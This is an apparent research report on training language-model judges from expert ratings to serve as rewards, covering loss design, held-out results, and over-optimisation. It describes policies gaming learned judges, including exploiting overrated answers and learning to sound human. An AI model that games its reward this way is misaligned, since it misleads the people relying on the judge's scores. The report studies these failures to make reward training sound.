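A judge could also reach an average of exactly 3.15 by giving 61 per cent probability to the digit 0, 31 per cent to 9 and 1 per cent to each digit in between. If the developers had trained on the average alone, this judge would have had a loss of zero, and training would not have changed it. Yet it puts most of its probability on the critique being either worthless or nearly perfect, and Cooper's mark rules out both. Its score would also be unstable. If a trivial change in wording moved five percentage points of probability from 0 to 9, the score would rise by 0.45 of a digit, whereas the same movement from 3 to 4 would raise it by 0.05. Under the bell-curve loss, this judge has a loss of 4.59, and training shifts its probabilities towards the middle.

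Ordinary mistakes raise the loss much less. A judge whose distribution has the right shape but is centred one digit too high has a loss of 1.92, only half a point above the minimum. If the distribution is centred four digits too high, the loss is 9.41.

### Results on held-out critiques

The developers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a new judge on each split for three epochs (passes through the training set). The trained judges had lower error than untrained Qwen on all five test sets. Their error was about halfway between that of untrained Qwen and that of Opus 4.8, and they often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. They did well to come this close, since they are much smaller and gave only one digit, while both Claude models reasoned in full and had three attempts averaged. Because the results agreed across splits, they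 are unlikely to come from a lucky division of the data, but all five splits draw on the same pool of critiques and mostly on one rater's marks.

Three epochs turned out to be too few. After three, a measure of how well the judge's scores fitted its own training ratings stood at 0.20. After twelve it stood at 0.98. The developers ran the longer training on one split, and because they set aside a quarter of the training positions as a check, that judge learned from 262 critiques instead of 343. It still did much better on the test set:

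| Ranking error on one held-out split | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The English error fell by 31 per cent after three epochs and by 52 per cent after twelve. The test error kept falling despite a near-perfect fit to the training ratings, which often means that a model has memorised them and will do worse on new material. The estimate that training closed half the gap comes from the three-epoch judges, so it probably understates what judges can learn from the ratings, though the twelve-epoch result rests on a single split.

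### What the judge may have learned instead

Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. The developers took the test-set critiques in one split that the expert had marked 0.1 or lower and looked at what the judge gave them:

| Critiques the expert marked 0.1 or lower | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
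| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

This removes the most damaging kind of error for a reward, since a policy gains most from answers that the judge rates highly and the expert rejects. But the count of zero comes from only 58 critiques. If the judge still overrated 5 per cent of such critiques, a sample of that size would show none about one time in twenty. A policy in training writes many thousands of answers, so even a rare error could come up often.

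The untrained judge's preference for bad writing by models has two possible explanations. It may have treated fluency and confidence, which models produce easily, as signs of quality. Or the preference may come from how LMCA was built, since Cooper and colleagues picked some of its model-written critiques because other judge models had overrated them. The developers consider this selection fairly weak, because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. If anything, the selection makes the dataset more useful for building a reward, since a policy in training will also learn to produce answers that judges overrate.

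Whichever explanation is right, the trained judge could have improved without assessing the arguments any better, because LMCA leaves open the shortcut of marking down text that sounds like a model wrote it.

The developers tested for this by rewording the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one on the reworded critiques, and its scores stayed very close to those for the originals. Mandarin translations changed the wording even more. After three epochs, the results on the translations were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The developers tried twelve epochs on one split, where the error in Mandarin nearly equalled the error in English.

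These tests rule out the simplest shortcut, in which the judge remembers phrases from its training set or reacts to particular words, but the judge could still rely on cues that survive a rewrite. A paraphrase or translation usually keeps a critique's length, the order of its points and its choice of objection. Suppose weak model-written critiques often accuse an argument of relying on a hidden premise. A judge could learn to distrust that accusation wherever it appears and still pass both tests. It would then fail on the two critiques of the "ought" from "is" argument, which both make the accusation, so pairs like that would be a better test than rewriting. Rewriting also barely changed untrained Qwen's scores, so its overrating of bad critiques can't have depended much on their exact wording.

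A judge that relied on spotting model-written text would be less useful as a reward than its test error suggests, because everything a policy writes is model-written. If the judge lowered every score by the same amount, GRPO would cancel the deduction when it subtracted the group average, and the accuracy the judge gained by telling models from people would not help training. If the judge lowered scores more for the answers that sounded most like a model, training would teach the policy to sound human.

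### Other ways to train a judge

Taking the score from a digit the model outputs is one of several ways to turn ratings into a judge. Researchers have mostly compared these methods using labels that are cheaper than expert ratings, such as preferences from ordinary annotators, another model's scores or exam answer keys.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, compared a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict with the oldest alternative, the single-number reward model of ordinary RLHF. They first fine-tuned the judge to imitate reasoning written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for 707 difficult and varied comparisons, then trained it with GRPO on thousands of further preference pairs. The judge earned a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the human label and a penalty when its answer was in the wrong format. For some models, the reward also included a term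 for how strongly the judge preferred the winner. The further pairs didn't need written reasoning, because GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning leads to the right verdict.

The researchers tested a reward model and a reasoning judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on the HelpSteer2 preference data, the reward model got 77.3 per cent right and the reasoning judge 85.3. With Llama-3-8B on the same data, they got 83.9 and 84.1. The reasoning judge's figures come from the better of two training methods, which slightly overstates its performance. The researchers also sorted another preference dataset into four groups by label quality and trained on each separately. On the two better groups, the reward model did as well as the reasoning judge or better. On the two worse groups, the reward model's accuracy fell below random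 guessing, while the reasoning judge's stayed fairly stable. A small set of careful expert ratings resembles the better groups, so this result gives expert projects less reason to prefer a reasoning judge than the HelpSteer2 results do.

Longer reasoning did not improve the judges. DeepSeek-R1 produces a long train of thought followed by a short explanation. The Llama judge scored 84.1 when trained on the explanation alone and 78.7 when trained on the whole text. In JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues also found no benefit from adding a reward for length.

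The JudgeLRM judges trained on about 100,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. The judge gives each of two answers a mark from 1 to 10. Most of its reward depends on the order of the marks, with 2 points for the right order and a loss of 1.5 for the wrong one. It can earn up to 1 more for marks close to GPT-4's, and 0.2 for a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 5, a judge that gave 9 and 4 would earn 2.8 points on these three terms, while one that gave 7 and 5 would earn 2.6. The reward therefore slightly favours exaggerated gaps. That does no harm when the judge only has to pick a winner, but GRPO responds to the size of the gaps between scores, so the exaggeration would affect a policy trained on this judge.

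The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with the human labels in the PandaLM test 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent for the untrained model and 73.6 per cent for the same model fine-tuned on GPT-4's scores without reinforcement learning. On a test labelled by GPT-4, the model trained with reinforcement learning beat the fine-tuned one by less than two percentage points.

A judge's agreement with another model can overstate its agreement with people. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 680,000 preference pairs built from a mixture of human and model labels. They tested the judges on two datasets that have both human and GPT-4 ratings of the same kind of output. On one dataset, the largest judge's ratings correlated at 0.81 with GPT-4's and 0.65 with people's. On the other, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.66.

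Wang and colleagues also found that training on long written critiques weakens the training signal for the verdict, because only a few tokens determine the verdict and the rest make the text read well. They therefore mixed in examples where the judge gives only the verdict, which improved its verdicts even when it wrote critiques at test time. The conceptual reasoning judge goes further and outputs only the verdict.

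An answer key can also supply the labels. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to logic and maths problems, with no human raters. Earlier judges tended to change their verdict when the two solutions swapped places, so the researchers sampled 16 judgements in each order and compared all 32 with each other. Suppose a judge always picks the solution it sees first, so that all 16 verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO compares judgements only within one order, where the rewards are all equal, so the judge learns nothing. Across both orders the average reward is a half, and training makes the wrong verdicts less likely because they score below it.

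The judge's accuracy rose from 49.1 to 56.9 per cent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons where it must be right with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25. Fine-tuning the same model on critiques from a larger model lowered its accuracy to 42.9, and DPO lowered it to 46.6. Xu and colleagues partly attribute this to the larger model's own weakness at judging reasoning. The judge that improved on JudgeBench got worse on other tests, falling from 83.3 to 77.8 on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 70.0 to 67.7 on long answers to general questions. A less capable starting model in the same study improved on all of these tests. Training a judge on one kind of expert rating is therefore likely to make it worse at judging other things, unless it was a weak judge before training.

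All the reinforcement learning methods above reward only the verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the reasons raters give for their preferences. The data is HelpSteer3, in which human annotators explain each preference in a sentence or two. During training, one copy of the judge (the student) is given only the prompt and the two answers, and writes an assessment. A second copy (the teacher) is also given the annotator's reason. At every token of the student's text, the method compares the probabilities the two copies give to the next token and adjusts the student towards the teacher. After training, the judge assesses answers without being given a reason.

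The effect is strongest where the judge chooses its criteria. Tokens that name or define a criterion made up 17 per cent of the text but 44 per cent of the total difference between the copies. In one example, the student gave a probability of 0.83 to listing originality as its criterion for a story. The annotator had cared that details were factually verifiable, and the teacher spread its probability over words such as correctness and fidelity. In other places the teacher became nearly certain of one word. Hong and colleagues suspected that training on such places would teach the judge to repeat a phrase, so they excluded the 70 per cent of tokens where the reason had most increased the teacher's certainty.

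The baseline was a judge built on the same 30-billion-parameter model but trained by reinforcement learning on the verdict alone. The judge trained on reasons was more accurate on subjective questions, scoring 80.5 per cent against 74.1 on chat, and 79.2 against 71.8 on choosing factual answers over merely persuasive ones. The verdict-only judge did better on one of the two maths tests, where the criterion is always clear, by 87.4 to 84.2. The researchers also used each judge to pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing, and a stronger model compared the picks with reference answers. The verdict-only judge's picks beat the reference 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the judge trained on reasons. The researchers did not train a policy on either judge.

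LMCA currently has too few comments for this method. But a rater who has spent ten minutes working out why a critique fails can add a sentence about it with little extra effort, so such comments seem worth requesting in any new set of expert ratings. Duplicated data can also make held-out accuracy misleading. After Hong and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3, about 35 per cent of its rows were exact duplicates, and about 918 of roughly 1,553 validation examples also appeared in the training set. They removed the copies; otherwise, the validation set would partly have tested the judge's memory.

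| How the judge learns | Labels in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit, bell-curve target (*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*) | Expert ratings | Ranking error on held-out LMCA critiques, one split | 0.111 untrained, 0.053 trained |
| Single number from preference pairs (Huang and colleagues) | Human preferences, not specialists' | RewardBench accuracy | 77.4% untrained, 77.3% trained |
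| Written reasoning, reward for the right verdict (Huang and colleagues) | The same preferences | RewardBench accuracy | 77.4% untrained, 85.3% trained |
| Written reasoning, reward for the right order and marks (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4's scores | Agreement with people on PandaLM | 64.0% untrained, 78.3% trained |
| Written reasoning, both orders compared (Xu and colleagues) | Answer keys | JudgeBench accuracy | 49.1% before, 56.9% after |
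| Annotators' written reasons (Hong and colleagues) | Human preferences with reasons | Average accuracy on two preference tests | 80.3% for verdict-only training, 82.5% with reasons |

The rows use different models and tests, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable. Only the conceptual reasoning judge learned to reproduce identified experts' ratings in their own field, and none of these studies tried two training methods on the same expert ratings. Scoring with a digit has one practical advantage. Huang and colleagues' judge picks the better of two answers, and they note that they can't use it directly as a reward because they lack absolute scores to train on. LMCA's raters gave each critique its own mark, so a judge trained on those marks can score every answer in a GRPO group separately.

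### Newer answers and new questions

A judge learns from answers that experts have already rated, but it then has to score answers from a better model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how this affects judges' accuracy. They sorted open models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On competition maths, the older models solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems per attempt and the newer ones 42 to 50 per cent. For each question, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. They trained three judges by three methods on about 70,000 pairs from one group and tested them on both groups. A judge counted as right only if it picked the correct answer whichever order the two were shown in.

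Judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers in every case, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on maths. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects including law and philosophy, the loss was only 0.1 to 1.8 points. The largest judge, Mistral-24B trained with DPO, shows the pattern on maths questions that were not in its training set:

| Accuracy of the judge | On older models' answers | On newer models' answers |
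|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained on older answers, then briefly on newer ones | 66.8% | 66.1% |
| Trained from scratch on newer answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

The untrained judge also lost 2.7 points on the newer answers, nearly as much as the trained judge's 3.2, and the pattern was broadly the same for the two smaller judges. Much of the loss therefore reflects how hard the newer answers are to judge, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are less obvious. Training on newer answers can avoid part of the loss, as the last row shows. It raised accuracy on them by 4.4 points but lowered accuracy on the older ones by 2.3. Across all the judges, this retraining raised accuracy on maths by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

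Singh and colleagues also tried updating the old judge with one further epoch on newer answers. Their accuracy figures suggest that this falls well short of training from scratch, although they conclude that it removes most of the advantage of starting again. The update raised the Mistral judge's accuracy on newer answers by 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 for training from scratch. For the two smaller judges, the gains were 3.3 compared with 7.0, and zero compared with 4.3. The updated judges did treat old and new answers more evenly, but for Mistral that was mostly because accuracy on the old ones fell.

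When rating new answers, the judges were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on questions from the training set in all but one case. The gap reached 10.2 points on maths and ranged from 1.2 to 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro. A likely reason is that these questions have a single right answer, so a judge that has seen a question before can remember the answer and look for it. A contested question has no such answer to remember, but a judge could learn which side the rater tends to favour and apply that to any new argument on the same topic.

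The usefulness of expert-trained judges depends heavily on how well they handle new questions. In Bansal and colleagues' run at Vanguard, nearly every question was new to the judge. The LMCA results are encouraging because training on just a few hundred examples halved a judge's error on held-out critiques.

Keeping a judge current also takes more work when only experts can supply the labels. Singh and colleagues could label a new model's answers automatically with an answer key. At the pace of LMCA's raters, 300 fresh expert ratings take 25 to 75 hours, and experts must rate again each time the policy's answers move far enough from the ones already rated.

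## When agreement with experts makes a score usable as reward

Fine-tuning halved one judge's error on held-out critiques, but a developer can't tell from that alone whether a policy trained on the judge would improve. A judge can agree closely with experts across a whole test set and still push the policy towards worse answers, because training uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Ye and Benton formalise this in a short derivation.

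### How one training step changes the experts' rating

The developer wants to raise the average rating that an expert would give the policy's answers. Call that average J:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big]$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, R(x, y) is the expert's rating of that answer, and the E averages over prompts. A training step changes the probabilities and leaves the ratings alone, so the change in J is

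$$\Delta J=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big]$$

The derivation then makes an approximation. It assumes that training raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to the judge's advantage for it, A(x, y):

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)$$

The small number η sets the size of the step. Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,A(x,y)\big]$$

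To first order, the expected change in the expert's rating is proportional to the average product of the expert's rating and the judge's advantage. The policy improves if this average is positive and gets worse if it is negative. The judge's advantages for a prompt add up to zero, so subtracting the expert's average rating for that prompt would not change the result. A judge's ability to predict which prompts draw better answers therefore does not contribute to the improvement.

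Suppose a test set has two prompts with two answers each, and the policy writes each answer half the time:

| Prompt | Answer | Expert's rating | Judge's score | Judge's advantage | Rating × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.045 |
| 1 | B | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.05 | +0.040 |
| 2 | C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.010 |
| 2 | D | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.005 |

Across the four answers, the judge's scores correlate with the expert's at 0.96. Almost all of that correlation comes from the judge scoring the answers to prompt 1 far above those to prompt 2. Within each prompt, the judge ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and the average product of the judge's and the expert's deviations from their prompt averages is −0.0025. Training on the judge's scores moves probability from A to B and from C to D, so the average expert rating falls from 0.50 towards 0.45.

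Conversely, a judge that scored the same four answers 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 would have an overall correlation of −0.96, yet training on it would raise the average rating towards 0.55.

Ye and Benton's summary statistic is the advantage correlation. For each prompt, they correlate the judge's advantages with the expert's, then average the correlations over prompts. The first judge above has an advantage correlation of −1 and the second has +1.

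The advantage correlation ignores the size of the differences. Suppose a judge always scores two answers 0.2 apart. On two prompts it ranks them correctly, but the expert scores them only 0.02 apart. On a third it ranks them in the wrong order, and the expert scores them 0.5 apart. The advantage correlation averages +0.33, but the average product is about −0.008, so the formula predicts that training would make the policy worse. It makes sense to compute both the correlation and the average product.

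LMCA's ranking error, which is calculated within one position at a time, is close to the product in the formula. The correlation that replaced it may also give a judge a better score for capturing differences between positions.

### Good correlations and poor choices

Real judges have the same problem in a milder form. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) took 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the dataset, which were not expert ratings. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and 81 per cent of the variation in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts rather than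 between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg then had the judge pick the best of the four answers and measured its recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieved. It was 21 per cent. Five judges on a smaller sample of 500 prompts gave a similar picture:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
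| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Agreement also depends heavily on which answers are in the test set. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer per prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar answers. The conceptual reasoning judge improved mostly on nearly worthless critiques, so it would probably be less helpful to a policy that has stopped writing them than its test error suggests.

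In one pilot, all four answers came from the same model, as in GRPO. The overall correlation was 0.70, the correlation within prompts was 0.29, and recovery was 2 per cent. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure could easily have been quite different.

Landesberg tested single choices and did not train a policy. A weak judge may help training more than these recovery figures suggest, because training accumulates small updates over thousands of prompts, and the formula predicts some improvement whenever the average product is positive. The figures do show that a judge with a respectable overall correlation can provide very little signal within prompts.

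Developers can raise a judge's measured agreement with people without changing which answers the judge prefers. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a few human labels to correct a judge's scores afterwards. Their method assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge's scale is stretched and may also shift with features such as an answer's length. The correction brought six judges closer to human ratings. In its simplest version, which leaves out those features, it only stretches and shifts the scale, so the answers stay in the same order.

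Landesberg applied order-preserving corrections to the five judges' scores. On average, these raised overall correlation by about 23 per cent but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Adding length to the correction, which can reorder answers, raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but the judges then picked the better of two answers less often.

### Tied scores

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. Two thirds of the pairs of similar answers tied, and on 99 per cent of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. In GRPO, tied answers get the same advantage, so training cannot favour the better one.

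*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures of ties during training. The first is the share of pairs of answers within a group that have equal rewards. If six of a group's eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 54 per cent. The second is the share of groups with no signal, in which every answer gets the same reward.

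One study trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, each question with its own rubric. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, ratings were less accurate than true/false marks in all four settings, measured against the consensus of three larger models. Yet ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, as graded by a larger model. The biggest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589.

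Most of the other gains were under 0.02, and some were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from a difference in scoring. A true/false verdict is marked right or wrong against a majority vote, while a rating loses a tenth of a point for each step away from the three models' average.

Finer scores did not help with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Its ratings also produced fewer ties, but they trained the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that a weak judge's extra distinctions are mostly noise, which GRPO treats as real differences.

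A judge's accuracy and its usefulness as reward sometimes rose or fell together. Having the judge give its verdict before its written critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, even though it did not consistently reduce ties. Having it mark all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. In the worst case, the share of groups with no signal rose from 2.6 to 33.8 per cent, though the policy's score on science questions fell only modestly, from 0.516 to 0.494.

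Repeated scoring is one way to break ties. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99 to 29 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Asking the judge to compare answers directly raised recovery from 21 to 61 per cent when there were two answers, but with four answers and every pair compared, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26 to 12 per cent. The conceptual reasoning judge avoids exact ties because its score is an average over ten probabilities, but nobody has tested whether its smallest score differences are meaningful.

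### Where the approximation fails

The formula describes one small step and assumes that training moves each answer's probability separately. In a real policy, answers share parameters, so rewarding one long answer can make long answers more likely on other prompts, including prompts where the expert would dislike them. The training algorithms used in practice also adjust and cap each update, so the policy doesn't move exactly in proportion to the advantages.

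Ye and Benton tested the formula's predictions against their runs, in which a stronger model served as the expert. The formula overestimated the gains and usually predicted improvement while the expert's rating was falling. A more exact version, computed from the model's gradients, predicted a fall at one point where the rating collapsed, but the actual fall was much larger. They suggest that quality collapses faster than it improves, because incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can suddenly ruin an answer.

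Over a long run, these errors show up as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

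They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-n selection followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and the gain from reinforcement learning followed

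$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, the selected answers would be no better than random ones. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

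Policies over-optimised less against reward models that were larger or trained on more data. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not apply to judges built from today's models, which can already grade before any training. The researchers also note that it contradicted some of their other results. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early, because the policy reached the same gold score at any given divergence with or without the penalty.

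A simple model explains part of the pattern. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. If an answer scores s, and the average score is m, its expected quality is

$$m+(s-m)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Under this model, if quality and error vary equally, quality rises half as much as the judge's score. But the gold score fell, so the judge's errors can't have been simple noise of this kind. A natural explanation is that the errors grow as answers become less like the rated ones.

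### What later work changed

Over-optimisation also affects methods that have no separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of human ones, and the formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

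Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing more divergence than log M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. In this form, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the ceiling by only about 15 per cent.

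Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the expert and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain for the smallest judge, compared with 80 per cent for a rule based on the square root of M. A plain logarithm fitted that judge almost as well, so diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover expert ratings of the policy's newest answers collected during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round gains less than the last.

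Researchers disagree about whether stronger policies exploit judges more. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference but compared only two policy sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares that result with work in which more capable agents often got higher scores on a faulty reward and did worse on the real goal. The answer matters most for expert-trained judges, because developers would want to use them to train the strongest policies.

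### Why agreement falls during training

In Ye and Benton's runs, the advantage correlation fell during training, and tended to fall faster with judges that the policy exploited more easily. One cause is that training selects for high-scoring answers, whether they score well because they are good or because the judge overrates them.

Successful training also reduces agreement by making answers more similar in quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose the quality of a prompt's answers has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's errors have one of 0.1. The judge's scores then correlate with quality at 0.89. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.45, and most of the remaining variation in scores comes from the judge's errors.

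The policy also starts to write answers unlike any the judge learned from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes generalising to new prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle for reward models. Ye and Benton saw this problem when they compared judges trained only on the untrained policy's answers with judges also trained on later ones. On answers close to the untrained policy's, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred training steps, the judges trained on later answers agreed with the expert more, a difference that a test on the untrained policy's answers would have missed.

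### What to measure before training

The first checks need no experts. The developer can sample answers from the policy in groups of the size training will use, score them with the judge, and count the ties and the groups with no signal. Scoring the same answers a second time shows how often the judge changes its ranking.

The policy that the developer intends to train should then write several answers to each prompt for experts to rate. Ye and Benton found that measuring the advantage correlation cleanly takes on the order of 1,000 rated samples, and for story writing they used 50 prompts with 16 answers each. At the pace of LMCA's raters, rating those 800 answers would take about 67 to 200 hours. The developer should use the ratings to calculate both the advantage correlation and the average product of rating and advantage. A second expert should rate some of the same answers, because the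 developer needs to know how well two experts agree within a prompt to interpret the judge's figure.

A cheaper test looks for early signs of over-optimisation. The judge picks the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers to each prompt, and experts rate the picks alongside a random answer without knowing which is which. With 50 prompts, that takes 200 ratings. If the experts' ratings stop rising as the number of answers grows while the judge's scores keep rising, the judge is already selecting answers that it overrates. Gao and colleagues found that the judge's score and the gold score were related in much the same way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so the test is a reasonable preview of training. However, it covers only answers that the untrained policy would sometimes write, and a trained policy will go beyond them. The developer should therefore reserve some expert time to repeat the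 within-prompt measurement on new answers during the run, and decide in advance how large a fall in the experts' ratings will stop it.

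## Training runs in which a stronger model stands in for the expert

The surest test of a judge is to train a policy on it and have experts rate the policy's answers throughout the run, but that would take up the expert time the judge is meant to save. Researchers have instead used a strong language model in place of the experts. Ye and Benton did this with Anthropic's models, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an open model from OpenAI in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

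In these studies the strong model's rating of an answer counts as the truth. A weaker model, the judge, learns from a limited number of those ratings, and the policy trains only on the judge's scores. Because the strong model is cheap compared with a person, the researchers can have it rate the policy's answers at any step and see when its ratings and the judge's scores diverge. They can also train a policy directly on the strong model's ratings, which shows how good the policy could have become with unlimited expert time. Gao and colleagues similarly used a large reward model in place of human raters.

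The design is good for comparing methods, since every method uses the same expert, but it is a weaker guide to how many ratings a human expert would have to give. A model expert follows the same instructions throughout and doesn't revise what a dimension means. Ye and Benton's story expert did vary when grading the same story repeatedly, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100, but LMCA's human raters also changed their marks after rechecking and discussing them. The judge and the model expert have also been trained on much the same text, so the judge probably starts closer to the model expert than to a philosopher or a doctor. The design also can't reveal the model expert's mistakes, because it defines quality as the expert's rating.

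### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton ran their experiments on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a topic given in one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. The researchers instructed it to write a detailed critique and then give a score from 0 to 100. They also told it to demand logical coherence and to dislike clichés and explicit philosophising. Qwen3-8B trained on 500 topics, and the researchers kept 150 for evaluation.

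In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to read a proposal for an AI safety project and plan the best first experiment that a single researcher could finish in about a week. The proposals came from two research training programmes, and about 300 were used for training and 60 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned at length about each plan, wrote a report on it and scored the plan on a scale where 50 represented the work of a median researcher in the field. In both tasks, the judge and the policy started from the same model.

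The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 scored answers. The expert's average rating rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training beyond that point caused mode collapse, in which a model's answers all become alike, so the researchers stopped the runs by hand and used the rating at that point as the ceiling.

They then reported every other method by its performance gap recovered:

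$$\text{PGR}=\frac{R_{\text{method}}-R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{ceiling}}-R_{\text{start}}}$$

Here R is the expert's average rating of the policy's answers, measured after training with the method, before any training, and at the ceiling. A method that raised the stories' average rating by 20 points would recover 20/39, or 51 per cent. On the research plans, the same percentage corresponds to about half as many points. The measure also depends on a judgement call about where to cut off direct training, so "100 per cent" means that a method matched the rating at that point.

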